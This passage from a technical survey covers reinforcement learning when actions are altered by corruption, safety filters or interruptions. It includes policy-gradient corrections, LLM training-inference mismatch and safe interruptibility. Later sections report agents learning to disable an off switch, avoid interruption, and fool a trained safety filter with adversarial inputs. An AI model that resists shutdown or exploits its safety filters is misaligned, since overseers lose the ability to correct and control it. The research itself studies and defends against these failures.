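Mandal and colleagues show that a stable policy and the policy with the highest average reward can differ even with one state and two actions. If the policy takes the first action with probability θ, that action's reward is 1/2 − εθ and the second action's is 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive constant. The second action is better whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy is θ = 0, which earns 1/2 per step. The average reward is 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ), which peaks at 1/2 + ε/8 when θ = 1/4.

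The loss is larger in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a second one that holds a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor expects each choice with the probability that the policy gives it. Under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. The stable policy therefore takes both and earns 5, while a policy that always takes one box earns 10.

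### Which of the two a learner finds

Bell and colleagues call a policy "strongly ratifiable" if, in every state, it takes only actions that have the highest value given the policy itself. Such a policy is greedy with respect to its own values in the environment it induces, so it is optimal there and therefore performatively stable.

They prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. The proof assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the limit and that its values become accurate whenever its policy converges. Q-learning and Sarsa meet the second condition with suitable learning rates and enough exploration, provided the environment depends continuously on the policy. In Simulation-Oversight, Q-learning that credits intended actions could therefore converge only to Sim and Exploit. This policy raises its return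 from −2.6 to 0.6, but it cannot reach 2.7.

Continuity also guarantees that at least one ratifiable policy exists. If the rule jumps, like the one that takes effect only at α = 1, there may be none. Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy's occupancy measure d, the expected discounted number of times each state-action pair occurs. They show that a stable occupancy measure exists if rewards and transitions change by at most ε_r and ε_p per unit change in d. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends the existence result to a class of games with several learners.

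Existence does not mean that retraining gets there. Mandal and colleagues prove convergence for a modified problem that subtracts a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the return. With S states, their condition is

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

With three states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that do not respond to the policy, the condition requires λ to exceed about 12,500. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns are at most 10, so a penalty of this size far outweighs them. The condition is only sufficient, and in Simulation-Oversight retraining settles after two rounds without any penalty.

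Learners that explore and adjust a little at a time can fail as well. In Death in Damascus, another puzzle from decision theory, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the city he predicts the agent will choose. Surviving earns 10. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also optimal and earns 5. An ε-greedy agent cannot settle on this policy because it always favours one city. A softmax agent, which uses a Boltzmann policy and gradually reduces its randomness, converged to the right mixture in a slightly asymmetric version when the reduction was slow enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which softmax agents provably never converge. The only ratifiable policy there is the even mixture, and the agent's updates push it away from that mixture when it gets close.

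### When stable and optimal policies coincide

If the environment barely responds to the policy, a stable policy is nearly optimal. Suppose that changing the deployed policy never alters the return of any given policy by more than δ. Let π_S be stable and π∗ optimal. Then

J(π∗,π∗) ≤ J(π∗,π_S) + δ ≤ J(π_S,π_S) + δ

The first step uses the limit on the environment's response, and the second uses stability. So the stable policy loses at most δ. If the environment does not respond, the two notions coincide, as in an ordinary MDP.

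Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, split the loss of any policy π in the same way:

J(π∗,π∗) − J(π,π) = [ J(π∗,π∗) − J(π∗,π) ] + [ J(π∗,π) − J(π,π) ]

Retraining affects only the second bracket. In Simulation-Oversight, the optimal policy would earn −2.7 in the environment that the stable policy brings about. The second bracket is therefore −2.7 − 0.6 = −3.3, which makes switching to the optimal policy look worse than keeping the stable one. The first bracket is 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4, so the total loss is 5.4 − 3.3 = 2.1.

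Basu and colleagues also bound the first bracket by the environment's sensitivity times a distance between the two policies. Their printed bound measures that distance only in the starting states, which is not enough in general. Q-learning's policy in Simulation-Oversight agrees with the optimal one in Choice, but the first bracket is again 5.4 because the supervisor responds to what happens in Sim. The distance has to include every state where the policy's behavior affects the environment's response.

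A strong response is harmless in some problems. Bell and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and plays a best response, a policy can be ratifiable only if it maximises the worst-case return. Since the opponent always inflicts the worst case, that policy is also optimal. Death in Damascus has this structure. In Newcomb's problem and Simulation-Oversight, by contrast, the environment rewards the agent for being disposed to pass up a gain, which a stable policy never does.

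### Searching for the optimal policy directly

Recent work seeks the optimal policy instead of the stable one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how J(π,π) changes by comparing the returns of slightly different policies, as an evolution strategy does. Such a search stops at a stationary policy, where no small change improves the return to first order. Every optimal policy is stationary, but a stable policy may not be.

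A stationary policy could still be a poor local optimum. Chen and Huang add a bonus, weighted by λ, for random behaviour and prove that if the bonus outweighs the environment's response, every stationary policy is optimal for the modified return. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough.

The condition is strict because a larger λ also increases one of the terms it has to outweigh. If transitions respond too strongly to the policy, no λ is large enough. With three states, three actions and γ = 0.9, the formula allows transition probabilities to change by at most about 0.00004 per unit change in the policy. The condition is much easier to meet when only the rewards respond, because a sufficiently large λ then always works, though it makes behaviour more random.

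Basu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for their own algorithm, which follows the gradient of J(π,π). For one class of problems, it comes within ϵ + 1/(1 − γ) of the optimal return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the 1/(1 − γ) term alone is half the range of possible returns. In their experiments, however, the algorithm earned clearly more than two methods that look for stable policies.

Bell and colleagues also mention learning a function that predicts the return from the policy itself, so that the learner compares policies rather than actions. They leave open how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, but its agent handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes.

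## Training on altered actions: policy gradients and safety filters

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, in small steps in the direction that raises the expected return. It uses a record of which action preceded each return, so when an outside process alters actions, the result depends on whether the record holds the intended or the executed action. Q-learning also depends on this choice, but it solves a well-defined problem with either record, whereas a policy-gradient method does not if it records the executed action and makes no correction.

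### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let G_t be the return from step t onward. In an ordinary MDP, the policy gradient theorem gives

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t G_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

The factor ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t), called the score, is the direction of parameter change that makes a_t more probable. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, averages the expression over sampled episodes.

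For a single decision, the expected return is Σ_a π(a)Q(a), so its gradient is Σ_a Q(a)∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) = π(a)∇ log π(a), this equals the average of Q(a)∇ log π(a) over actions drawn from π. Averaging over recorded actions therefore estimates the gradient only if those actions were drawn from the same π that appears in ∇ log π(a).

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number z_a, called a logit, for each action a, and chooses a with probability π(a) proportional to e^{z_a}. The score of action a is 1 − π(a) for its own logit and −π(a') for the logit of every other action a'. The scores average to zero over actions drawn from π, so adding a constant to every return does not change the expected gradient. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average return, to reduce noise.

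### Which action to score

Suppose the policy on the bridge chooses Forward and Careful with probability one half each, and Jump with negligible probability. The corruption rule again turns Forward into Jump with probability 0.3. The environment then executes Forward 35% of the time for a reward of 10, Jump 15% for −10, and Careful 50% for 7.

If the learner scores the intended action, it credits Forward with both the 10s and the −10s, which average 4. The expected gradient is 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 7 × 0.5 = −0.75 for Forward's logit and +0.75 for Careful's. This is the ordinary policy gradient of the altered MDP, so the estimate is unbiased for that problem.

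If the learner scores the executed action, the −10s count against Jump. The update lowers Jump's logit and raises the other two. The push on Forward becomes 0.35 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 7 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 10 × 0.5 = +0.75, and the push on Careful is also +0.75. The agent therefore learns to avoid Jump, which it hardly ever chose, and this step doesn't change its preference between Forward and Careful.

The learner can correct its record by multiplying each executed action's contribution by an importance weight, which is the probability of intending that action divided by the probability of executing it. The weight is 0.5/0.35 ≈ 1.43 for Forward, 1 for Careful and 0 for Jump. The weighted record has the same averages as one in which every intended action was executed, so this estimate targets the underlying MDP and pushes the agent towards Forward.

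| Action scored | Push on Forward | Push on Careful | Push on Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Executed, uncorrected | +0.75 | +0.75 | −1.5 |
| Executed, reweighted | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

The uncorrected pushes are not the gradient of either problem, and they change when a constant c is added to every reward. The push on an action's logit changes by c times the difference between the action's executed and intended probabilities. With c = 20, the rewards become 30, 27 and 10, and the pushes become −2.25, +0.75 and +1.5, so Jump now gets the largest positive push. With c = 10, the pushes happen to match the altered MDP's gradient, because a Jump then earns 0 and it doesn't matter which action gets the credit.

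The outcome also depends on the starting policy. With the original rewards, an uncorrected learner drifts towards Forward if its initial probability of choosing Forward is above 0.5, and towards Careful otherwise. Subtracting the average reward lowers this threshold to about 0.18 but does not remove the dependence.

### Reweighting over several steps

In a longer problem, weighting each step by its own ratio is not enough. Nothing alters Short at the start, so its ratio is 1. If the agent intends Forward on the bridge, the returns that follow Short still average 3.6, and the learner shifts towards Long. This is the plan that maximising the empirical policy value produced. To remove the later corruption too, the learner has to multiply in the ratio from the bridge, 1/0.7 for an executed Forward and 0 for a Jump. The average is then 0.9 × 0.7 × (1/0.7) × 10 = 9. (The ratios of earlier steps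 also belong in the product, because they correct how often each state occurs.)

Reweighting can't recover information about an action that the environment never executes. If the agent often chooses an action but the environment rarely executes it, the action's weight is large, so a few samples dominate the estimate.

### Scoring by the executed probability

If the designer knows the corruption rule, the learner can also estimate the altered MDP's gradient from executed actions. It scores each executed action b by ∇ log π_C(b|s), where π_C is the executed policy. On the bridge, a Jump has probability 0.3π(Forward), whose logarithm has the same gradient as log π(Forward). The update therefore correctly attributes the Jump's outcome to the choice of Forward.

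In general, ∇ log π_C(b|s) is the average score of the intended actions that could have led to b, weighted by how likely each is given b. Replacing the score of the intended action with this average leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cannot increase the variance of the gradient estimate.

A version of this also works when the rule depends on the whole policy, but scoring the intended action does not. In the inverting bandit, all intended actions earn the same on average, so scoring them produces updates that are only noise around zero. Differentiating log P_A(b|π) instead gives the true gradient, but the learner needs the formula for P_A.

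REINFORCE earned a reward of −0.54, the lowest of the five methods that Langlois and Everitt tried on this bandit. It ended with average probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.00 for the three actions. Under such a policy, the environment executes the third action, which earns −1, about 69% of the time. Langlois and Everitt do not specify which action their REINFORCE agent scored, and they leave its behaviour to future work. Scoring the executed action without correction would explain why the third action's probability fell to zero, since the expected updates from an even start are +1/3, 0 and −1/3. It would not explain the nearly even split between the other two, because the expected updates continue to favour the first.

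### Clipped commands

Many robot motors accept only commands within a fixed range. Policies for such robots usually draw each command from a normal distribution, which has no bounds, and the environment clips commands outside the range to the nearest limit. Standard implementations compute the gradient from the log-probability of the command as drawn, before clipping. The drawn command is the intended action, so the gradient is correct for the altered MDP.

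The estimate is also noisier than necessary. Suppose actions are clipped to between −1 and 1, and the policy is normal with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Draws of 1.2 and 2 both become 1 and have the same consequences, but they contribute 1.6 and 4.8 times the return to the gradient for the mean. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) gives every draw beyond a limit the same score, which is the gradient of the log probability of drawing beyond that limit, about 2.1 in this example. The paper proves that the estimate remains unbiased and that its variance is never higher, and is strictly lower for the usual normal policies. For actions with several components, the proof assumes that the policy draws each component independently.

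They also describe their method as the ordinary policy gradient of a "clipped distribution", which follows the normal curve inside the range and puts the probability outside it on the two limits. This distribution is the executed policy, so their estimator scores the executed action by the probability of executing it.

Storing the clipped command and computing its score from the original normal density biases the gradient. In the example, each clipped draw would get a score of 0.8 instead of the correct average of 2.1. Even if every command earned a reward of 1, leaving nothing to learn, the expected gradient for the mean would be −0.46, which would move the mean away from the limit.

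Fujita and Maeda first measured the noise on a problem with one state and a fixed policy by estimating the gradient 10,000 times from batches of five actions. Their method had lower variance and no visible bias. The benefit shrank when the policy rarely chose actions outside the range, and with batches of 100 the learning curves were hard to tell apart.

They then added the correction to PPO and TRPO, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms, and tested it on ten simulated robot tasks with 50 runs each. By the p-values in their results, the average return over training improved significantly on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO (their text gives different counts). The largest gains were on a humanoid robot trained for ten million steps, where the average return rose from 3,107 to 3,650 with PPO and from 2,744 to 3,353 with TRPO. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic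 Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the correction as one of PPO's less frequently used modifications.

### Two programs, one language model

Reinforcement learning for language models has a mismatch of this kind even though no one replaces any action. Each token, a word or part of a word, is an action, and the text so far is the state. For speed, one program (the inference engine) samples the model's responses and another (the trainer) computes the gradients. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes the difference to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which differs between the two programs.

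The trainer's policy π is then the intended policy, and the engine's policy μ is the executed one. Scoring tokens drawn from μ with ∇ log π gives the uncorrected estimator. The importance weight of a token is π/μ, and the weight of a whole response is the product of these ratios over its tokens.

Small differences in the token ratios compound over a long response. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical ratio is off by about 5%. Over 1,000 tokens, the weights become so uneven that 100 responses are about as useful as 8 equally weighted ones. The 8% is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², divided by the number of weights w. This fraction is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when a few dominate. *Beyond Precision* describes plain importance weighting as infeasible for this reason, whether applied per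 token or per response.

The usual compromise is to limit the weights. Truncated importance sampling caps each weight at a constant, while masked importance sampling discards samples whose weights are too extreme. Both reduce noise but add some bias. In the bridge example, capping weights at 1.2, when Forward's full weight is 1.43, reduces the push towards Forward from 0.75 to 0.35. The push also depends on the reward scale again, and adding 10 to every reward changes it from 0.35 to −0.05.

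In the experiments in *Beyond Precision*, truncation and masking sometimes only delayed training collapse. The paper treats the mismatch as partly an optimisation problem and proposes a learning-rate schedule.

Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the truncation but sets a lower cap on a token's weight the more confident the model is in that token. Killian proves that this replaces the unbounded term in the error of exact importance sampling with a bounded one, but introduces a controlled bias. In tests on three models and five mathematical reasoning benchmarks, the method had the highest average accuracy on each model among the methods compared. Raising very small weights to a minimum value lowered accuracy on held-out problems.

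Rounding is only one source of mismatch. Many systems let the engine go on sampling with old weights while the trainer updates its own copy. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects by running the trainer's program with the engine's old weights:

log π_new − log μ_old = (log π_new − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ_old)

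The first bracket is the lag between old and new weights, and the second is the numerical discrepancy. They report that a correction that stabilises training under one of these can fail under the other. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, importance weighting failed at the step where the effective sample size of the lag ratio fell below one half. Their method recentres the numerical discrepancy, clips the lag ratio, and copies the current weights to the engine whenever the effective sample size falls below one half.

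All of these corrections target the return of the trainer's policy. But users of the finished model usually receive text from an inference engine, so the engine's policy, μ, is arguably the one to optimise. That would require the gradient of log μ, which the trainer does not compute. As long as the two policies are nearly equal, their returns are too, so the choice of target matters less than keeping biased updates from accumulating.

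### Filters that replace, project or mask

A safety filter alters actions on purpose. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, survey 47 works on filters that guarantee safety during training as well as afterwards, and they sort the methods into three types:

- Replacement exchanges an unsafe action for a safe one, either a random draw from the safe actions or the output of a backup controller.
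- Projection exchanges an unsafe action for the nearest safe one.
- Masking restricts the agent's choice to safe actions in advance.

Replacement and projection fit the form C(b|s,a), so each defines an altered MDP. Masking a finite set of actions instead rescales the policy, and the learner should score the action with the rescaled policy, which produced it. Similarly, the Q-learning target should take the maximum over safe actions only.

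Suppose a policy gives Forward and Careful a probability of 0.25 each and Jump 0.5, and a mask forbids Jump, so the environment executes Forward and Careful half the time each. The correct pushes on Forward, Careful and Jump are +0.75, −0.75 and 0. If the learner scores the masked actions with the original policy, the pushes are +2.875, +1.375 and −4.25, which at least moves the agent away from Jump. But if every reward is lower by 20, as might happen in a task that penalizes time, the push on Jump becomes +5.75, and the policy puts more and more probability on the forbidden action.

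Another kind of mask, for continuous actions, shrinks the whole action range to fit the safe range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and only those between −0.2 and 0.2 are safe, an intended 0.5 becomes 0.1. Krasowski and colleagues' version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre.

### What to store when a filter intervenes

Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to record experience for learning. The learner can store the proposed action with the reward received, store it with an added penalty whenever the filter intervenes, or store the safe action. After an intervention, it can also store both the penalised proposal and the safe action as separate entries.

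An agent that trains on its stored proposals solves the altered MDP. Adding a penalty for proposals that the filter changes leaves the best achievable return the same, provided the filter never changes an action that it could itself have substituted. The agent can then avoid the penalty by proposing the substitute itself, or the best of the possible substitutes if the filter picks one at random. Every optimal policy of the penalised problem therefore proposes only safe actions in the states it reaches.

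Storing the safe action suits Q-learning because Q-learning is off-policy. If a policy-gradient method does the same without importance weights, it uses the uncorrected estimator. The error should be larger under random replacement than under projection, because a random substitute can lie far from the actions the policy would choose, and the score of a Gaussian policy grows with that distance.

The experiments fit this account. Krasowski and colleagues trained five algorithms, ten times each, to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Agents trained without a filter still broke the safety limits after their performance had converged, while filtered agents never did. On the quadrotor task, averaged over the algorithms, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection.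 Its reward was also higher than the average for the unfiltered agents. Storing the safe action helped under projection but hurt under replacement, and the harm was greatest with PPO.

With the plain proposal stored, replacement achieved higher reward than projection or masking and intervened less often. Under projection, all proposals beyond the boundary that map to the same safe action have the same value, so nothing draws the policy back inside unless a penalty is added. Krasowski and colleagues observed another problem with projection, that an action on the boundary often leaves few safe actions at the next step.

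Krasowski and colleagues also cite Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, who argue that policy-gradient methods must include the projection in the gradient. Whether this is necessary depends on the method. A score-based method that stores the proposed actions already accounts for the filter. A method such as DDPG, which improves its actor by differentiating the critic, needs the derivative of the projection if the critic evaluates executed actions. Krasowski and colleagues leave open whether the correction matters in practice or whether a penalty is enough. Their two tasks are simple, and a badly chosen penalty could distort behaviour in other tasks.

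An agent that keeps exploring may incur the penalty even if its plan never proposes the penalized action. Suppose a filter replaces Jump with Forward, proposing Jump carries a penalty of 50, and the agent chooses at random 30% of the time on the bridge. Even if it otherwise proposes Forward, the bridge is worth only 4.7, and Short is worth 4.2. An on-policy learner would therefore take Long, although following Short and then Forward without exploring earns 9 and never triggers the filter.

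### Optimal among policies that never fail

Oh and colleagues ask whether a filter lowers the return an agent can eventually reach. They begin with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Failure may already be unavoidable from some other states, as when a car is going too fast to stop before a wall. The safe set, Ω∗, is the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the agent forever. An action is safe if every state it may lead to is in Ω∗.

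A perfect filter meets two conditions. It always outputs a safe action, and it leaves every safe action unchanged. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and does not change over time, that every training episode starts in Ω∗, and that rewards are bounded. Transitions and rewards must also stay the same over time. (There are some technical conditions on the state and action spaces as well.) It has three parts:

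- Whatever policies the learner tries, the agent stays in Ω∗.
- An algorithm that converges on every stationary, discounted MDP with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

The last part follows from comparing the highest return the agent can achieve through the filter with the return of the best safe policy. The filter ensures that every executed action is safe, so the agent cannot do better than the best safe policy. It also leaves that policy's actions unchanged, so the agent can achieve at least the same return.

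The optimum in this theorem is therefore the best value among policies with no chance of failure, which may be well below the optimum of the underlying MDP. Suppose Forward on the bridge led to a fall once in a thousand crossings, with a reward of −10, and the designer counted a fall as a failure. The plan Short then Forward would still earn about 8.98, but a perfect filter would forbid Forward, and the best remaining plan, Short then Careful, earns 6.3. Oh and colleagues' claim that filtering does not degrade performance excludes the plan worth 8.98 from the comparison.

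The condition that the filter leave safe actions alone matters just as much. If Forward is safe but an overcautious filter blocks it, the agent again earns 6.3, this time with no gain in safety.

Exact methods for computing Ω∗ become impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. Oh and colleagues therefore tested learned approximations on a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities. A value-based filter used a neural network to assess whether the proposed action was safe. A rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action, followed by control from the backup controller, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

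On two driving tasks with five runs each, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agents. On the task of circling at speed inside a square wall, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and got clearly higher returns, probably because it spent less of its training on attempts that ended at the wall. The theorem doesn't predict higher returns, since it compares exact optima. The results also don't directly test the theorem's last part, because neither filter was perfect.

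### Without the filter

The theorem covers the policy and the filter together. Oh and colleagues recommend deploying the policy with the filter used in training. The policy alone may be unsafe. If the filter replaces an unsafe proposal with the best safe action, the agent gets the same return as if it had proposed that action directly, so an agent that learns from returns has no reason to prefer either proposal.

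Suppose the filter on the bridge again turns Jump into Forward, with no penalty. A policy-gradient learner that starts with equal probabilities and records its proposed actions receives expected gradients of +1/3 on Forward's logit, −2/3 on Careful's and +1/3 on Jump's. Forward and Jump rise together until each has a probability of about one half. Short is then worth 9 with the filter, but if the filter is removed, the bridge is worth (10 − 10)/2 = 0, and so is Short. A penalty of 1 for proposing Jump breaks the tie between Forward and Jump by lowering Jump's value to 9. Jump's logit still rises at first, because 9 is above the policy's average, but it falls once the policy earns more than 9 on the bridge.

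When an action is masked, the correct score is always zero for that action's logit, so the agent never learns that the action is bad. Without the mask, the action's probability depends on the initial parameters or on what the network has learned about other actions.

The filter's intervention rate gives some indication of how much the policy depends on the filter. Until the first intervention, the agent behaves exactly as it would without the filter. But if the filter intervenes independently on even 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one intervention. After that point, an agent running without the filter may be in a state that never occurred in training.

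An approximate filter can fail even while it remains in place. Its errors are part of the altered MDP, so a learner that maximises return will exploit them if doing so increases return. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to fool a trained filter with adversarial inputs. A filter's error rate on an untrained agent's actions is therefore a poor guide to its error rate after training has shifted the agent's proposals towards the errors that increase return.

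## Being switched off and being damaged

An agent can sometimes influence whether its later actions will be corrupted. A robot might disable its own off switch, or take a route that wears out its motors. If its value function evaluates the executed policy, the robot has the same reason to avoid interruption as to avoid damage, but if it evaluates the intended policy, the robot has no reason to avoid either.

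A variant of the bridge problem illustrates this numerically. Suppose that on the bridge, a rule replaces the agent's intended action with Stop half the time, and Stop ends the episode with a reward of 0. At the start, the agent has a third option, Prepare, which gives a reward of −2, removes the corruption and leads to the bridge.

| Choice at the start | Value if intended actions follow | Value if executed actions follow |
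|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 | 6 |
| Short | 9 | 4.5 |
| Prepare | 7 | 7 |

An agent that uses the middle column takes Short and earns 4.5 on average, while one that uses the last column takes Prepare and earns 7. If the stops come from a loose joint, Prepare means tightening it, which the designer wants. If they come from a supervisor, Prepare means cutting the wire to the off switch. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a learning rule that uses only these numbers will get one case wrong.

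### Interruptions as part of the policy

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time the robot spends walking, an outing earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data can also introduce bias. If the operator steps in just when an outing is about to go wrong, the remaining episodes make outings look better than they are.

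Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. An initiation function I(h), between 0 and 1, specifies when to interrupt, given the history h. An interruption policy π_INT specifies what the agent then does, such as stepping back from a cliff. A number θ_t limits how often interruptions take effect at step t. The interruption operator turns a policy π into

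INT_θ(π)(a|h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a|h)

In an MDP, I and π_INT depend only on the current state. The operator is then the earlier model of random replacement, with ρ = θ_t I(s) and replacement actions drawn from π_INT. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ_t and I describe how likely the agent is to obey once someone has pressed the button, not how likely a human is to press it.

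### What safe interruptibility requires

Suppose an agent learns under interruptions until step t, and the interruptions then stop for good. Safe interruptibility compares the value of the agent's own policy π from that point with the value of the optimal policy. The agent is strongly safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, some sequence θ_t that rises to 1 makes the difference between these values go to zero as t grows. The weak version requires only the average of the difference over time to go to zero. Both policies start from the same history because, outside well-behaved MDPs, the agent may have made mistakes that no policy can undo.

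An agent that maximises its return under interruptions can fail even the weak version. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, there are two states and the discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, action a earns 1 and takes the agent to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action a would also earn 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing.

Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Once θ reaches 0.5, this plan is worth less than 1.75, but staying in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The agent therefore stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. If the interruptions stopped, its policy would be worth 0.2 less than the optimum.

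### How often the operator may interrupt

If an agent obeyed every interruption in some state, it might never try its own actions there and could not learn their values. The limit θ_t must therefore stay below 1 while it rises towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the following rates allow enough exploration for an ε-greedy agent on its nth visit to a state, where c and c' are constants between 0 and 1:

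ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c'/√n

To try a given one of m actions, the agent may have to ignore an interruption, then explore, then happen to pick that action. On the nth visit, the probability of all three is at least cc'/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries every action infinitely often.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With four actions and c = c' = 1, the agent is guaranteed to try each action only about 3.6 times on average in a million visits to a state. It also ignores every interruption on its first visit to a state. A smaller c' makes it ignore fewer interruptions early on but reduces the guaranteed exploration proportionally. Another valid schedule, θ_t = 1 − c'/log t, depends on time instead of visits. With c' = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without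 losing the convergence guarantees.

### Which learners are safely interruptible

Q-learning is strongly safely interruptible if it explores enough, because its target uses the best next action whether or not an interruption follows. Ordinary Sarsa is not even weakly safely interruptible. Its target uses the executed next action, so it converges to the values given by the earlier backup for random replacement. In the two-state example, an agent that follows these values stays in state 1.

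Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its update target from the agent's own policy, so it is a case of Virtual Sarsa. Safe Sarsa is strongly safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning.

They also prove a result for an agent that learns from its whole history and can face any deterministic computable environment. This agent, designed by Lattimore and Hutter, has a list of all such environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. Occasionally it takes a run of random actions, which may expose a wrong choice. (AIXI, a better-known idealised agent, would not do here because it does not explore enough.)

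Interruptions could cut these exploratory runs short. If it takes τ particular actions in a row to rule out a wrong environment, the agent needs τ steps without interruption. When θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t+1), the chance of this is about (1/log t)^τ, which falls slowly enough for the agent to get infinitely many opportunities. The original agent started exploratory runs with probability 1/t, which would have required θ_t to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log log t. Orseau and Armstrong raised the probability to about 1/(2√t). After a million steps, their version can obey about 93% of interruptions, compared with 62% at the slower rate. They prove that this version is weakly safely interruptible.

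Orseau and Armstrong present this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown. But the agent's model of the world contains no off switch and no copy of the agent, so an interruption looks to it like its own choice. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the approach applies only to state spaces that include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. The theorem does not cover an agent that models its own hardware. The definition also does not suit scheduled interruptions. If an operator switches a robot off every night at 2 a.m., Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to accept this but also to put down what it is carrying first, which requires it to expect the interruption.

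### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues built one small grid to test how agents respond to interruption and another to test how they respond to self-damage. In the off-switch grid, the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal that gives a reward of 50. Each step reduces the total reward by 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. One cell in the corridor stops the agent for the rest of the episode with probability one half. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

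*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives a return of 42 for the direct route without an interruption and 38 for the detour to the button. An interrupted agent loses 1 point on each of 100 steps, so the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29. Pressing the button gives a much higher return, but the grid's designers want the agent to ignore it, so they score safety only by the return on uninterrupted episodes, which favours the direct route by 4. They warn that this score can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

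In the other grid, the agent can collect gold worth 50 and drink whisky worth 5 on the way. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to avoid the corruption.

They trained each deep learning agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, trained on executed actions, ignored the button but drank the whisky. Rainbow avoided the whisky when they replaced its Q-learning update with a Sarsa update. They left A2C out of the whisky test because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

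Langlois and Everitt ran the same four algorithms on modified versions of both grids. In the original off-switch grid, whether an agent in the interruption cell can move depends on what happened earlier. They added a separate cell for interrupted agents, so that the corruption depends only on the state. They also shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they biased the moves away from the gold. After drinking, an agent that always intends to go right does so only 19% of the time and goes left 36% of the time.

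| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each algorithm gets one grid right and the other wrong. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the experiment. Its figures give 15 runs per agent but its appendix gives 10, and the table of results gives ten times as many training steps as the appendix. The appendix reports the same final behaviour in every run. However, the curve for Virtual Sarsa shows it disabling the switch more often near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate that made individual runs alternate between strategies. The overall pattern matches their theory's prediction.

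### The incentives on an influence diagram

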